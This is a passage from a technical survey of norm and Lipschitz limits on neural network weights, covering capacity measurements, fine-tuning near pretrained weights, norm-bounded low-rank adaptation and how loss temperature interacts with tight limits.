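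Test error did not rise, although a network that misclassifies more than a third of its training images might be expected to do much worse on new ones. Graf and colleagues note that strong weight decay can also keep training error above zero, but typically with a large increase in test error. They do not report a weight-decay run with the same training error, so the size of the constraints' advantage over weight decay is unknown. An ordinary network stopped early, at 36% training error, would have been another useful comparison.

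They also trained networks on randomly permuted labels. Networks of this kind can fit such labels perfectly without limits, but the limits kept them from reaching zero training error. The limits therefore reduced the networks' ability to memorise noise, as a reduction in capacity should. However, the networks with limits could not fully fit the true labels either, so this test does not show that the limits affected noise more than signal.

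### Why similar capacity was enough for every task

| Data | Norm-driven capacity, no limits | Norm-driven capacity, both limits | Reduction | Parameter-driven capacity, no limits → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 56-fold | 880 → 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 650-fold | 930 → 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 51,000-fold | 1,100 → 890 |

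The norm-driven capacity was 4,500 times higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 without limits, but only 5 times higher with them. Graf and colleagues conclude that harder tasks do not need much more capacity, and that ordinary training on them mainly adds excess capacity. The limits reduced the parameter-driven measure by only 11% to 19%, as expected from its weak dependence on norms.

The product of Lipschitz constants explains most of these differences. By the rule for residual blocks, two convolutions with a constant of 0.80 each give a block a bound of 1 + 0.8², or 1.64, and eight such blocks together have a bound of 52. The same calculation with the medians from ordinary training gives about 32,000 for CIFAR-10, 1.1 million for CIFAR-100 and 127 million for Tiny ImageNet. The calculation leaves out the slightly larger constant of the pooling shortcuts. The distance limits contributed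 much less, because they lowered the median distances by at most a factor of 2.2. The capacities of the networks trained with limits are similar across the three tasks mainly because the chosen Lipschitz limit was the same for all of them.

The same limit could work for all three tasks because the networks only had to match the test error of ordinary training, which was much higher on the harder tasks. They did not have to fit the training images equally well, and their training error rose from 6% on CIFAR-10 to 41% on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary training continues until it fits every image, which takes larger norms on a harder task. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports a related pattern during training, where the Lipschitz constants of all the networks studied had to grow for them to fit the data. Than likewise found that the weight norms of a ResNet18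 often rose well above 1 in every layer. On Tiny ImageNet, fitting the last 41% of training images took a great deal of capacity but did not improve predictions on test images.

When the limits were tightened beyond the chosen values, test error rose faster on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on the easier CIFAR-10, and fewer combinations in the grid kept it close to its level without limits. In one version of the paper, a figure caption describes this as less excess capacity on harder tasks, although the abstract reports that excess capacity increases with difficulty. These can both be true, because the limits chosen for Tiny ImageNet were the furthest below the values reached in ordinary training but left the least room for further tightening.

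Graf and colleagues did not test why the limits can be tightened less on datasets with more classes. One likely reason is that a dataset with 100 or 200 classes contains more pairs of similar images from different classes, and a Lipschitz limit restricts the margins on those pairs. Tightening at first removes training fit that does not help on new images, but beyond some point it removes distinctions needed to classify them. The CIFAR-10 network also had 3 points of test error to spare at its chosen limits, while the Tiny ImageNet network had none.

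### A network without shortcuts

Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment on both CIFAR datasets with an 11-layer convolutional network that had no shortcut connections. They fixed the final layer, as in the ResNet18. The weights satisfied the limits only near the end of training, as described earlier.

| Data | Limits | Lipschitz constant | Distance | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) | Norm-driven capacity |
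|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 4.66 | 370 | 0% | 17% | 17 | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 1.80 | 200 | 0% | 17% | 17 | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 11.53 | 854 | 0% | 47% | 47 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 1.80 | 200 | 3% | 47% | 43 | 6.6 × 10⁸ |

The norm-driven capacity fell 1,800-fold on CIFAR-10 and 15 million-fold on CIFAR-100, far more than for the ResNet18 on the same datasets. The gap did not change on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 4 points, and higher training error accounts for about 3 of them. (Rounding accounts for the rest, since test error was 47% in both cases.)

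In the network without shortcuts, capacity fell sharply while training fit stayed almost perfect, and the gap barely changed. This is strong evidence against reading the ResNet18 results as proof that lower capacity shrinks the gap. Under slightly tighter limits, Graf and colleagues found networks with a noticeably smaller gap and slightly worse test accuracy. They attribute the smaller gap mainly to training error rising above zero, as in the ResNet18.

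They also write that the norm-driven capacity correlates better with the observed gaps than the parameter-driven capacity. Among the ResNet18 results, networks with higher norm-driven capacity tend to have larger gaps. But the two 11-layer networks with limits have gaps of 17 and 43 points despite having the same capacity, 6.6 × 10⁸. Networks within the same limits can have very different gaps, and which network training produces depends on the data as well as on the limits.

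The 11-layer results support the claim about excess capacity. Training under the same limits matched the test error of ordinary training on both datasets, even though the norms reached without limits were far larger on CIFAR-100. Graf and colleagues suspect that enforcing limits disturbs optimisation more in a network without shortcuts.

### How much the design supports

Graf and colleagues used the test images to choose the limits. They argue that this is legitimate in an exploratory study of how far capacity can fall. However, it weakens any claim that the limits improve test error, because choosing from a grid of noisy results favours lucky runs. There is also no single most restrictive combination of the two limits. For example, combining a Lipschitz limit of 0.7 with a distance limit of 90 gives a tighter Lipschitz limit but a looser distance limit than combining 0.8 with 50.

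The grid has one run for each combination of limits and no error bars. The 10,000 test images in each CIFAR dataset are enough to measure one network's error to within about 1 point, but the variation between seeds could be larger. The falls in test error of 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CIFAR-100 are therefore uncertain. The rises in training error of 36 and 41 points are far too large to be due to selection or chance. Results also change fairly smoothly with the limits across neighbouring runs, so the findings are less likely to depend on a single odd result.

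The baseline was also weak. Without limits, the ResNet18 had a test error of 24% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on CIFAR-100. The 11-layer network, also without augmentation or batch normalisation, reached 17% and 47%. Even with limits, the ResNet18 was still 4 to 5 points worse than this simpler network. The wide residual networks of Gouk and colleagues, which had batch normalisation, had a test error of about 5% on CIFAR-10 without limits.

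Training settings can change test error by more than the limits did. In their comparison of capacity bounds, Graf and colleagues trained a close relative of the 11-layer network for half as many epochs, starting from a much lower learning rate. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 22%, 5 points higher than in the later experiment. The two versions also differed in how they shrank the feature maps and in their final layers, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Still, a better-tuned ResNet18 without limits might have removed the 3-point advantage of the network with limits, and might have been harder to match at the same low capacity.

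The capacity values depend on the margin γ used in the bounds. Networks with limits misclassified some training images, so their smallest margin was negative and could not serve as γ. Graf and colleagues set γ to 1 for the ResNet18 with limits. For the networks without limits, they set γ to 11.2 on CIFAR-10, 23.4 on CIFAR-100 and 24.7 on Tiny ImageNet, so that the training ramp loss matched that of the network with limits.

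This choice is sensible because any difference between the two bounds on population error then comes from complexity. It also makes the reported reductions smaller. The norm-driven bound is almost exactly proportional to 1/γ, so with γ = 1 for both CIFAR-100 networks, capacity would have fallen about 15,000-fold instead of 650-fold.

However, matching the ramp loss compares the networks at a poor fit. Since the network with limits had a training error of 36% on CIFAR-100, the ramp loss was at least 36% for both networks. At a smaller γ, the network without limits could reach a much lower ramp loss, with a higher capacity value, but the network with limits could not reach that loss at any γ. The comparison therefore shows how much capacity a network can lose if a high training loss is acceptable, but not how much it can lose while fitting the data equally well.

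The capacity of the networks without limits, which is the baseline for measuring the excess, is also uncertain. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, presents cases where a small change in the learning rate or optimiser greatly alters a norm-based measure but barely affects accuracy. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimiser, the measure based on Frobenius distance from initialisation levelled off and then collapsed at a learning rate of 0.001 but declined smoothly at 0.01, although accuracy followed a similar course in both cases. A 650-fold or 51,000-fold reduction found with one training recipe could therefore be quite different with another. The capacity with limits is more stable because the limits fix it in advance, apart from the choice of γ.

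Repeating the ResNet18 grid with several seeds, a stronger baseline and separate images for choosing the limits would settle many of these doubts. Some later work has studied the measures instead. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds from the distance from initialisation, measured with a path norm, which combines the weights along each route from input to output. It also proves lower bounds on the complexity of networks whose weights stay within a given Frobenius distance of their initial values. These results cover two-layer networks, so they cannot replace the capacity values of the ResNet18 or the 11-layer network.

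### Equal test error but different behaviour

Two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes. To look for such differences, Graf and colleagues trained 50 ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, 25 without limits and 25 with a Lipschitz limit of 0.8 and a distance limit of 70. They used these runs to compare class bias, robustness and pruning, rather than to measure how much the generalisation gap varies.

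CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so an unbiased network should predict each class about 100 times. The networks without limits came closer to this. With limits, the number of predictions for a class varied much more between networks, and 24 of the 25 networks predicted "chimpanzee" at least 100 times. The networks without limits were also biased towards that class, but less strongly.

Graf and colleagues found 32 favoured or disfavoured classes in the networks without limits and only 5 in those with limits, even though the biases were stronger with limits. They appear to have counted a class if its average number of predictions was more than one standard deviation from 100. The networks with limits had much larger standard deviations, so fewer classes met this criterion.

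For the comparison of robustness, they took 1,024 test images that all 50 networks classified correctly and altered them with increasing strength. The results depended on the type of change:

- Against four attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, including the fast gradient and projected gradient methods, the networks with limits kept more of their correct answers.
- Against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, the two groups did equally well. The same was true for reduced contrast and blurring.
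- Against random Gaussian or uniform noise, the networks with limits did worse, which surprised Graf and colleagues.

A smaller Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness if the margins shrink as well. The values of γ suggest that the margins shrank a lot, since γ = 1 with the limits gave the same training ramp loss as γ = 23.4 without them. The limits improve robustness only if they reduce the sensitivity of the scores by more than they reduce the margins, which can depend on the type of input change.

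The networks with limits also tolerated less pruning. Graf and colleagues pruned by setting the smallest weights to zero, without further training. Removing up to 15% of the weights hardly affected either group. To keep median test accuracy at 46%, they could remove 20% of the weights from the networks with limits and 30% from those without. To keep it at 45%, they could remove 30% and 40% respectively. A network can therefore lose most of its norm-driven capacity and still need more of its individual weights than an ordinary network.

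Pruning can also push the distance from initialisation above its limit. As more weights become zero, this distance approaches the norm of the initial weights, which was typically above the limit of 70. Graf and colleagues suggest measuring distance from zero instead when combining norm limits with pruning, and their bounds allow this.

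## Limits on distance from pretrained weights

Graf and colleagues measured distance from random starting weights, and a network usually has to move well away from those before it classifies anything accurately. Fine-tuning instead starts with a network already trained on a large dataset, replaces the final layer to suit the new classes and continues training on a small dataset. If the pretrained layers already respond to useful shapes and textures, a good network for the new task may lie close to the pretrained weights. A distance limit can then exclude most other networks without excluding that one.

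This matters most when data are scarce. One dataset in this section has 1,020 training images of flowers in 102 classes, or ten per class. A large network can fit so few images in many ways, and it is hard to tell from the training images alone which of these will work on new ones. The MARS bound described earlier shrinks in proportion to the permitted distance, but that helps only if some network within that distance has low training loss.

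Before 2020, the usual way to keep weights close to their pretrained values was to add a penalty to the loss. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) penalised the squared Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. This method, L2-SP, helped even when combined with early stopping, and the paper proposed it as the standard baseline for transfer learning.

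### Rescaling the change row by row

In their fine-tuning paper, Gouk and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit on each layer,

‖Wⱼ − Wⱼ⁰‖ ≤ γⱼ,

where Wⱼ⁰ holds the pretrained weights of layer j. They projected the weights after every update. All the pretrained layers shared one value of γ, and the new final layer had its own. An automated search chose both values in 20 trials on validation images.

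For Euclidean distance, the projection shrinks the layer's whole change by one factor whenever it is too large. This radial step is also the orthogonal projection, because the permitted set is a ball. The MARS distance is within γ exactly when the absolute changes in every row sum to at most γ, so each row has its own rescaling:

new row = w⁰ + (w − w⁰) / max(1, ‖w − w⁰‖₁/γ).

Suppose γ is 1 and two rows have changed by (1.5, −0.5) and (0.4, 0.2). The absolute changes sum to 2 in the first row and 0.6 in the second, so rescaling reduces the first change to (0.75, −0.25) and leaves the second unchanged. Orthogonal projection would turn the first change into (1, 0). Gouk and colleagues chose rescaling because the known algorithms for orthogonal projection process the entries in sequence, which is poorly suited to graphics processors.

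### Penalties against projections

Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101, a large residual network, and EfficientNetB0, a small network designed for phones. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs. The seven fine-tuning datasets had between 1,020 and 10,518 training images each and covered aircraft, butterflies, flowers, pets, faces of public figures (PubFig), textures (DTD) and everyday objects (Caltech). The table shows ResNet-101's mean test accuracy, in percent, over five random seeds. Label smoothing, in the last column, trains the network on slightly less certain labels and does not restrict the weights directly.

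| Data | Plain | Euclidean penalty (L2-SP) | MARS penalty | Euclidean projection | MARS projection | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.81 | 60.16 | 58.52 | 69.61 | 72.04 | 60.86 |
| Butterfly | 70.02 | 76.56 | 69.54 | 77.97 | 79.50 | 76.52 |
| Flowers | 76.68 | 83.11 | 75.90 | 86.91 | 87.42 | 86.49 |
| Pets | 84.19 | 86.23 | 84.22 | 90.47 | 89.23 | 90.50 |
| PubFig | 75.36 | 83.79 | 79.17 | 84.14 | 88.75 | 84.38 |
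| DTD | 66.15 | 69.87 | 69.53 | 70.97 | 70.23 | 68.08 |
| Caltech | 75.32 | 79.94 | 79.19 | 78.45 | 79.11 | 80.04 |

For both distances, projection gave higher accuracy than the penalty on six of the seven datasets. On Caltech, both penalties did slightly better than the corresponding projections, and label smoothing did best. Label smoothing also tied with Euclidean projection on Pets. MARS projection had the highest accuracy on four datasets, but Euclidean projection beat it on Pets and DTD.

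When used as a penalty, the MARS distance did worse than the Euclidean distance on all seven datasets, so the 13.5-point difference between MARS projection and MARS penalty on Aircraft overstates the general advantage of limits. The MARS penalty probably did worse because the MARS norm depends only on the row with the largest sum. At each step, the penalty acts on that row alone, whereas the projection applies the limit to every row. With Euclidean distance, where the penalty works better, projection gained 9.5 points over the penalty on Aircraft but only 0.4 on PubFig, far less than the variation between seeds.

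For EfficientNetB0, the Euclidean penalty already raised accuracy on Aircraft from 54.58% to 69.26%. Gouk and colleagues see the advantage of projections over penalties as the main trend in their results across both networks. They give no training accuracies for this comparison, so we do not know how much each method reduced the generalisation gap.

The advantage disappeared in a second set of experiments, which copied the setup of an earlier paper and included random crops and flips. MARS projection scored 88.7% on dog breeds, 79.6% on birds and 86.3% on food, compared with 88.3%, 79.5% and 86.4% for L2-SP. Gouk and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data overlapped with these datasets, so any method that stayed close to the pretrained weights would do well. But they identify an overlap only for the dogs and birds, and the scores were just as close for food. Data augmentation may have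 provided part of the benefit that the limits gave in the main experiments.

### Why a penalty and a limit can produce different networks

For suitable convex problems, every limit has a matching penalty weight that leads to the same solution. The proof treats the penalised loss as the Lagrangian of the constrained problem. It applies only when training has reached a stationary point, where the penalised loss has zero slope, and deep networks rarely reach such a point. Gouk and colleagues point out that people usually stop training when accuracy levels off. In their runs with the MARS penalty on Pets, the training loss kept falling throughout or levelled off much later than the accuracy.

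A convex example with one weight shows the effect of stopping early. The weight w starts at 0, and the loss is (w − 3)²/2. A limit of 2 on |w| and a penalty of 1 × |w| both eventually give w = 2. After ten gradient steps of size 0.1, however, w is 1.30 with the penalty and 1.95 with the limit, and the losses, excluding the penalty, are 1.44 and 0.55. The penalty slows the weight from the first step, while the limit has no effect until the weight reaches it. In deep networks, the nonconvex loss described earlier is another reason for the results to differ.

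Gouk and colleagues also plotted the MARS distance of each layer from its pretrained weights after fine-tuning on Pets. Both the penalty and the projection reduced these distances compared with plain fine-tuning. Many layers ended exactly at the limit with projection, while the distances did not cluster at any one value with the penalty.

The histograms show that the limit was active, but they are weaker evidence that the penalty failed to act like a limit. Even in a convex problem, equal limits on two layers generally correspond to unequal penalty weights. For example, if the layers' losses are (u − 3)²/2 and (v − 5)²/2, where u and v are their distances from the pretrained weights, limits of 2 on both match penalty weights of 1 and 3. A shared weight of 1 would give distances of 2 and 4. Gouk and colleagues used one penalty weight for all the pretrained layers, so the distances would have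 varied even if training had fully converged. Part of the advantage of projection could therefore come from giving every layer the same limit.

### From underfitting to overfitting

To see how the limit controls capacity, Gouk and colleagues multiplied the tuned limits by a common factor and fine-tuned both networks on Pets again. Accuracy was low under very tight limits, peaked at the tuned values and fell a little as the limits loosened. They describe this as a change from underfitting to overfitting, as their theory predicts.

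Very loose limits did little harm, which the paper attributes to early stopping. In a separate experiment on MNIST, the norms of the trained weights stopped growing once the limit was raised beyond some point, apparently because training ended before the weights had moved far enough to reach it. A limit that the weights never reach has no effect, so accuracy should return to the level of plain fine-tuning. For ResNet-101 on Pets, that level was 5 to 6 points below the results with tuned limits.

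### Learning a separate limit for each layer

One shared radius is crude if some layers need to change more than others. But tuning each radius by hand is impossible in a large network, because a standard vision transformer has 154 groups of weights and even two options per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces TPGM, which learns the radii during training. The radii start close to zero. After an ordinary update on training images, TPGM freezes the weights and adjusts the radii by gradient descent to lower the loss of the projected network on held-out images. It then projects the weights using the new radii.

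They were mainly interested in shifted data, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training images. In one experiment they fine-tuned a ResNet50 on photographs of objects in 345 classes and tested it on photographs and images in four other styles, such as sketches and clip art. The network came from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

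| Method | Photographs, all data | Other styles, all data | Photographs, 10% of data | Other styles, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.93 | 34.18 | 57.35 | 19.10 |
| L2-SP | 82.07 | 38.26 | 61.41 | 22.99 |
| "MARS-SP" | 77.19 | 28.19 | 52.53 | 16.34 |
| TPGM | 83.64 | 39.65 | 73.16 | 30.42 |

TPGM gained 2.7 points on photographs with all the data. With a tenth of the data, it gained 15.8 points and learned much smaller radii. Layers near the input had the smallest radii, which fits the common view that early layers learn general features. Training only the batch normalisation layers, a much simpler restriction, did almost as well on the small dataset, with 71.04% on photographs and 29.99% on the other styles.

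The "MARS-SP" row is weak evidence against fixed limits, although it seems to contradict the earlier success of MARS projection. Tian and colleagues describe MARS-SP as a projection with one fixed radius and call it very sensitive to tuning, but the name originally referred to the MARS penalty, and a 2024 paper from the same group describes it as a penalty. The result is also 3.7 points below plain fine-tuning, which suggests poor tuning, since a loose enough limit has no effect.

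The theory behind TPGM is for a linear model with fewer training examples than weights. Movement in directions that the training data cover can correct errors in the pretrained weights, while movement in other directions only adds risk. The resulting bound on the expected loss is linear in the share of the movement that the projection keeps. The bound is therefore smallest when the projection keeps all of the movement or none of it, and cannot explain why an intermediate radius should be best.

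Learned radii can also be too tight. With a ResNet50 pretrained by another method, TPGM scored 81.66% on photographs and 37.27% on the other styles. Smoothing the radii across layers raised the score on photographs to 82.66% but lowered the score on the other styles to 36.86%.

For a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, a single projection after training raised average accuracy on three shifted test sets from 40.6% to 48.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet itself stayed at 84.2%. Projecting only at the end had ruined the ResNet18s of Graf and colleagues. It worked here because the points on the straight line between the transformer's pretrained and fine-tuned weights also give accurate networks.

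*Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster method, FTP, which needs no held-out images because it adjusts the radii with gradients from the next training batch. On the task in the table, FTP took 0.68 seconds per step, compared with 1.07 for TPGM and 0.58 for plain fine-tuning, and scored 84.22% on photographs and 39.94% on the other styles. FTP has a setting to counter underfitting by weakening or blocking the gradients that would shrink the radii. The paper also connects the MARS projection to robustness. Because the MARS norm is an operator norm, fine-tuning with this projection can raise a linear layer's Lipschitz constant by at most γ.

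### The same distance with different results

*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) tested whether total distance is the right quantity to restrict. Its method, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), restrains a layer only when the current gradient would move it back towards its pretrained weights. At a strength of 1, SPD then stops the layer from moving further from those weights than it was before the update, and higher strengths can pull it closer. The table shows results for a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on clip art, with distance measured over all the weights.

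| Method and strength | Distance moved | Accuracy on clip art (%) | Accuracy on four other styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.59 | 79.91 | 41.34 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.90 | 41.13 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.74 | 37.20 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.25 | 14.90 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.67 | 45.27 |

L2-SP never improved accuracy on the other styles by more than half a point, and strong penalties lowered accuracy on all styles, which Tian and colleagues attribute to poor fitting. At the same distance of 0.34, SPD was 4 points more accurate than L2-SP on the other styles, so accuracy also depends on which layers move and when. SPD also raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA on eight common-sense tests from 74.7% to 77.8%, although the lower figure came from an earlier paper.

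Later methods also vary how strongly they restrain the weights. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) increases the restraint as the weights move away from their pretrained values, because a strong restraint at the start of training can cause underfitting. *MAPS* (2025) keeps some modules closer to their pretrained weights than others in models that control robots from images and instructions. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that preserving weights does not improve robustness to shifted data for every architecture. It instead penalises changes in the model's outputs on simulated shifted images.

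### Norm-bounded low-rank adaptation

Large language models are usually too big to fine-tune in full. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained matrix and learns a change to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. This keeps the rank of the change small but doesn't limit its norm. The change is the difference between the new and pretrained weights, so bounding its norm limits the distance between them.

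*Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) introduces NB-LoRA, which builds the bound into the formula for the change to the pretrained weights, so training needs no projection. In the rank-one case, the change is 2s times the outer product of two vectors a and b, with ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 1. The product of their lengths is at most 1/2, so the spectral norm of the change is at most s. For higher ranks, two thin matrices replace the vectors, and the Cayley transform ensures that they meet the corresponding constraint. NB-LoRA can produce every change within the chosen limits on rank and singular values. The limits on singular values can be set to bound the spectral, Frobenius or nuclear norm.

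NB-LoRA's main benefit for language models was that it tolerated high learning rates. On school mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 scored 87.1% with NB-LoRA at its best learning rate and 86.2% with ordinary LoRA. At the highest rate, LoRA training failed, while NB-LoRA still scored 83.3%. NB-LoRA took about 9% longer to train. Over three smaller models, the best average scores on mathematics and coding were 52.3% and 51.6%. The norm bound may not explain all of the benefit, because the new formula also prevents the very small initial gradients that slow down ordinary LoRA.

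A tight limit made a much larger difference to how much a vision transformer retained from pretraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one on photographs of house numbers, then tested it again on ImageNet. With ordinary LoRA, ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80% to below 10%. Much of the fall came before accuracy on house numbers levelled off, so early stopping would not have prevented it. When the change to each weight matrix was limited to a tenth of the pretrained matrix's nuclear norm, measured in the same norm, ImageNet accuracy stayed high and accuracy on house numbers was about as good as with LoRA. The two tasks measure adaptation and forgetting, but neither result gives a generalisation gap.

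Some related methods control the norm less strictly. *DeLoRA* (2025) keeps the change inside a ball scaled to the norm of the pretrained weights, but training can enlarge the ball. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, store the change as singular values and directions, and clip the values at a chosen quantile of the pretrained matrix's singular values. A penalty keeps the directions only approximately orthogonal, so the spectral norm of the change can slightly exceed the cap. They report better results on new tasks and less forgetting than with LoRA. Their theorem connects larger changes to forgetting through the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the pretrained model is to each direction of change. If the model is barely sensitive to any one direction, that eigenvalue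 is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the size of a change to the weights only partly explains forgetting. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how strong a change to each layer must be to create a dominant new direction nearly orthogonal to all the pretrained ones. Among changes of equal norm, the layers that crossed this threshold accounted for the forgetting. A rule based on the thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task.

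Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured both training fit and forgetting. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The Wikipedia column shows how well the model retained its earlier abilities.

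| Method | Training mixture | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Three heavily restricted adapters | 9.7–11.5 | 13.0–13.2 |
| LoRA with a reward for spreading the change | 4.53 | 14.65 |

The restricted adapters, which have very few trainable weights rather than a norm limit, forgot little because they learned little. The method in the last row rewards changes that spread evenly over many singular directions, and it reduced forgetting while slightly improving training fit. A spectral cap can also spread changes across directions. If no singular value may exceed 1, a change with a squared Frobenius norm of 100 must use at least 100 directions. This approach makes the total Euclidean distance large while keeping the change in any one direction small, whereas L2-SP shrinks the total distance. Sawada and Goyal tried such a cap using NB-LoRA's formula, which spread the change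 more evenly but often made training unstable.

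## Why tight limits make training data harder to fit

A norm limit can raise training error or training loss for three reasons:

- No network within the limit fits the data.
- Some permitted networks classify the data correctly, but a low loss requires larger scores than the limit allows.
- A permitted network fits the data with a low loss, but the optimiser does not find it.

A looser limit or a different kind of network helps with the first cause, a change to the loss helps with the second, and a better training method helps with the third. A high training error alone is not enough to identify the cause.

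### How small scores raise the loss

A network can separate two classes with a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The score is 0 on the decision boundary, so under a Lipschitz limit L, the score of a point at distance r from the boundary is at most Lr in magnitude.

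A correctly classified point 0.5 from the boundary can therefore score at most 0.5 under a limit of 1, so its loss is at least 0.474. Under a limit of 10 it can score up to 5, and its loss can fall to 0.0067. Two networks that reach these maximum scores may have the same boundary and predictions, but the first has about 70 times the loss of the second on this point. The first is also less confident, giving the correct class a probability of 62% rather than 99.3%.

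Small scores can also raise the training error, because the function with the lowest loss may not be the one with the fewest mistakes. Suppose one negative example lies at 0 on a line and nine positive examples lie at 0.1. Scores of −0.05 and 0.05 classify all ten correctly and satisfy a limit of 1, but any function that does both has an average loss of at least 0.649. The lowest average loss under that limit is 0.316, from scores of 2.11 and 2.21, which misclassify the negative example and so give a training error of 10%. Once the limit is above 28.3, the function with the lowest loss classifies all ten correctly.

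### The same boundaries under a limit of 1

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) argues that a Lipschitz limit on the whole network does not restrict classification. Any network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so g/L has a constant of 1. Dividing by L rescales the scores without changing any prediction, so the two networks have the same accuracy, and the same small changes to an image fool both.

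*Pay attention to your loss* constructs a 1-Lipschitz function that separates two classes. The function's score is the distance from a point to the class boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving a point by r changes this distance by at most r, so the function is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. For several classes, the paper's appendix gives the correct class this distance as its score and every other class 0. If the classes lie a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies every point correctly.

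Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reached 99.96% training accuracy, so limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant to 1 did not prevent it from memorising the labels.

Multiplying the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before computing the loss compensates for their small size. A limit of 1 with τ = 10 gives exactly the same losses as a limit of 10 with τ = 1. Most software uses τ = 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues think this partly explains the poor accuracy others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. With a tuned loss, a small convolutional network without shortcuts, batch normalisation or dropout reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

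The temperature also controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, a change to the input cannot alter the prediction if it is shorter than the absolute score, so large scores guarantee robustness. At a high temperature, the loss of a correctly classified example is close to zero even if its score is small, so training mostly reduces the loss on the remaining mistakes. At a low temperature, the loss is approximately ln 2 − τs/2, which falls at the same rate for every example as s rises. Training then raises the average of s, even if this misclassifies a minority of examples, as in the ten-point example. Béthune and colleagues prove that in the low-temperature limit, the error can be close to 50% for some pairs of classes that do not overlap.

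One experiment measured how the temperature of the loss affects the generalisation gap by training 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At low temperatures, training and held-out accuracy were close together, but both levelled off early. At high temperatures, the gap was larger and took more data to close. The Lipschitz limit was 1 throughout, so a numerical limit means little without the scale of the loss.

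The same argument explains some of the large norms in ordinary networks. Logistic loss never reaches zero at a finite score, so training can keep lowering it by enlarging the weights even after the network classifies every example correctly. In an unconstrained network trained on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. Some of the excess capacity that Graf and colleagues removed may likewise have enlarged the scores without changing the decision boundaries much.

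### When training error still rises

Training error rises in many norm-limited networks, by 36 points in the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 of Graf and colleagues. This is consistent with the argument of Béthune and colleagues, which assumes that the network's output can be scaled down without changing in any other way. A plain chain of ReLU layers meets this condition, because dividing each layer's weights by a constant and adjusting the biases to match only rescales the output. In such a network, limits on the layers' operator norms therefore do not exclude any decision boundary.

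A residual block computes x + g(x), so shrinking the weights inside g changes the balance between the two terms as well as the scale of the output. The ResNet18 was made of these blocks, and its weights also had to stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. These limits may therefore have excluded decision boundaries that would have fitted the training images. The small margins of the constrained networks suggest that the loss also contributed to the poor fit. Training with the same limits and a higher temperature would help separate these causes.

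Limits on the whole network allow a clearer comparison. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz limits from 1 to 128, with the temperature absorbed into the limit. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy; for example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 80%. The average confidence in the table is the accuracy plus the reported signed calibration error. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification is guaranteed to stay the same under any change of Euclidean length below 0.14. All values are percentages.

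| Lipschitz limit | Test accuracy | Average confidence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| None | 93.0 | 97.7 | – |

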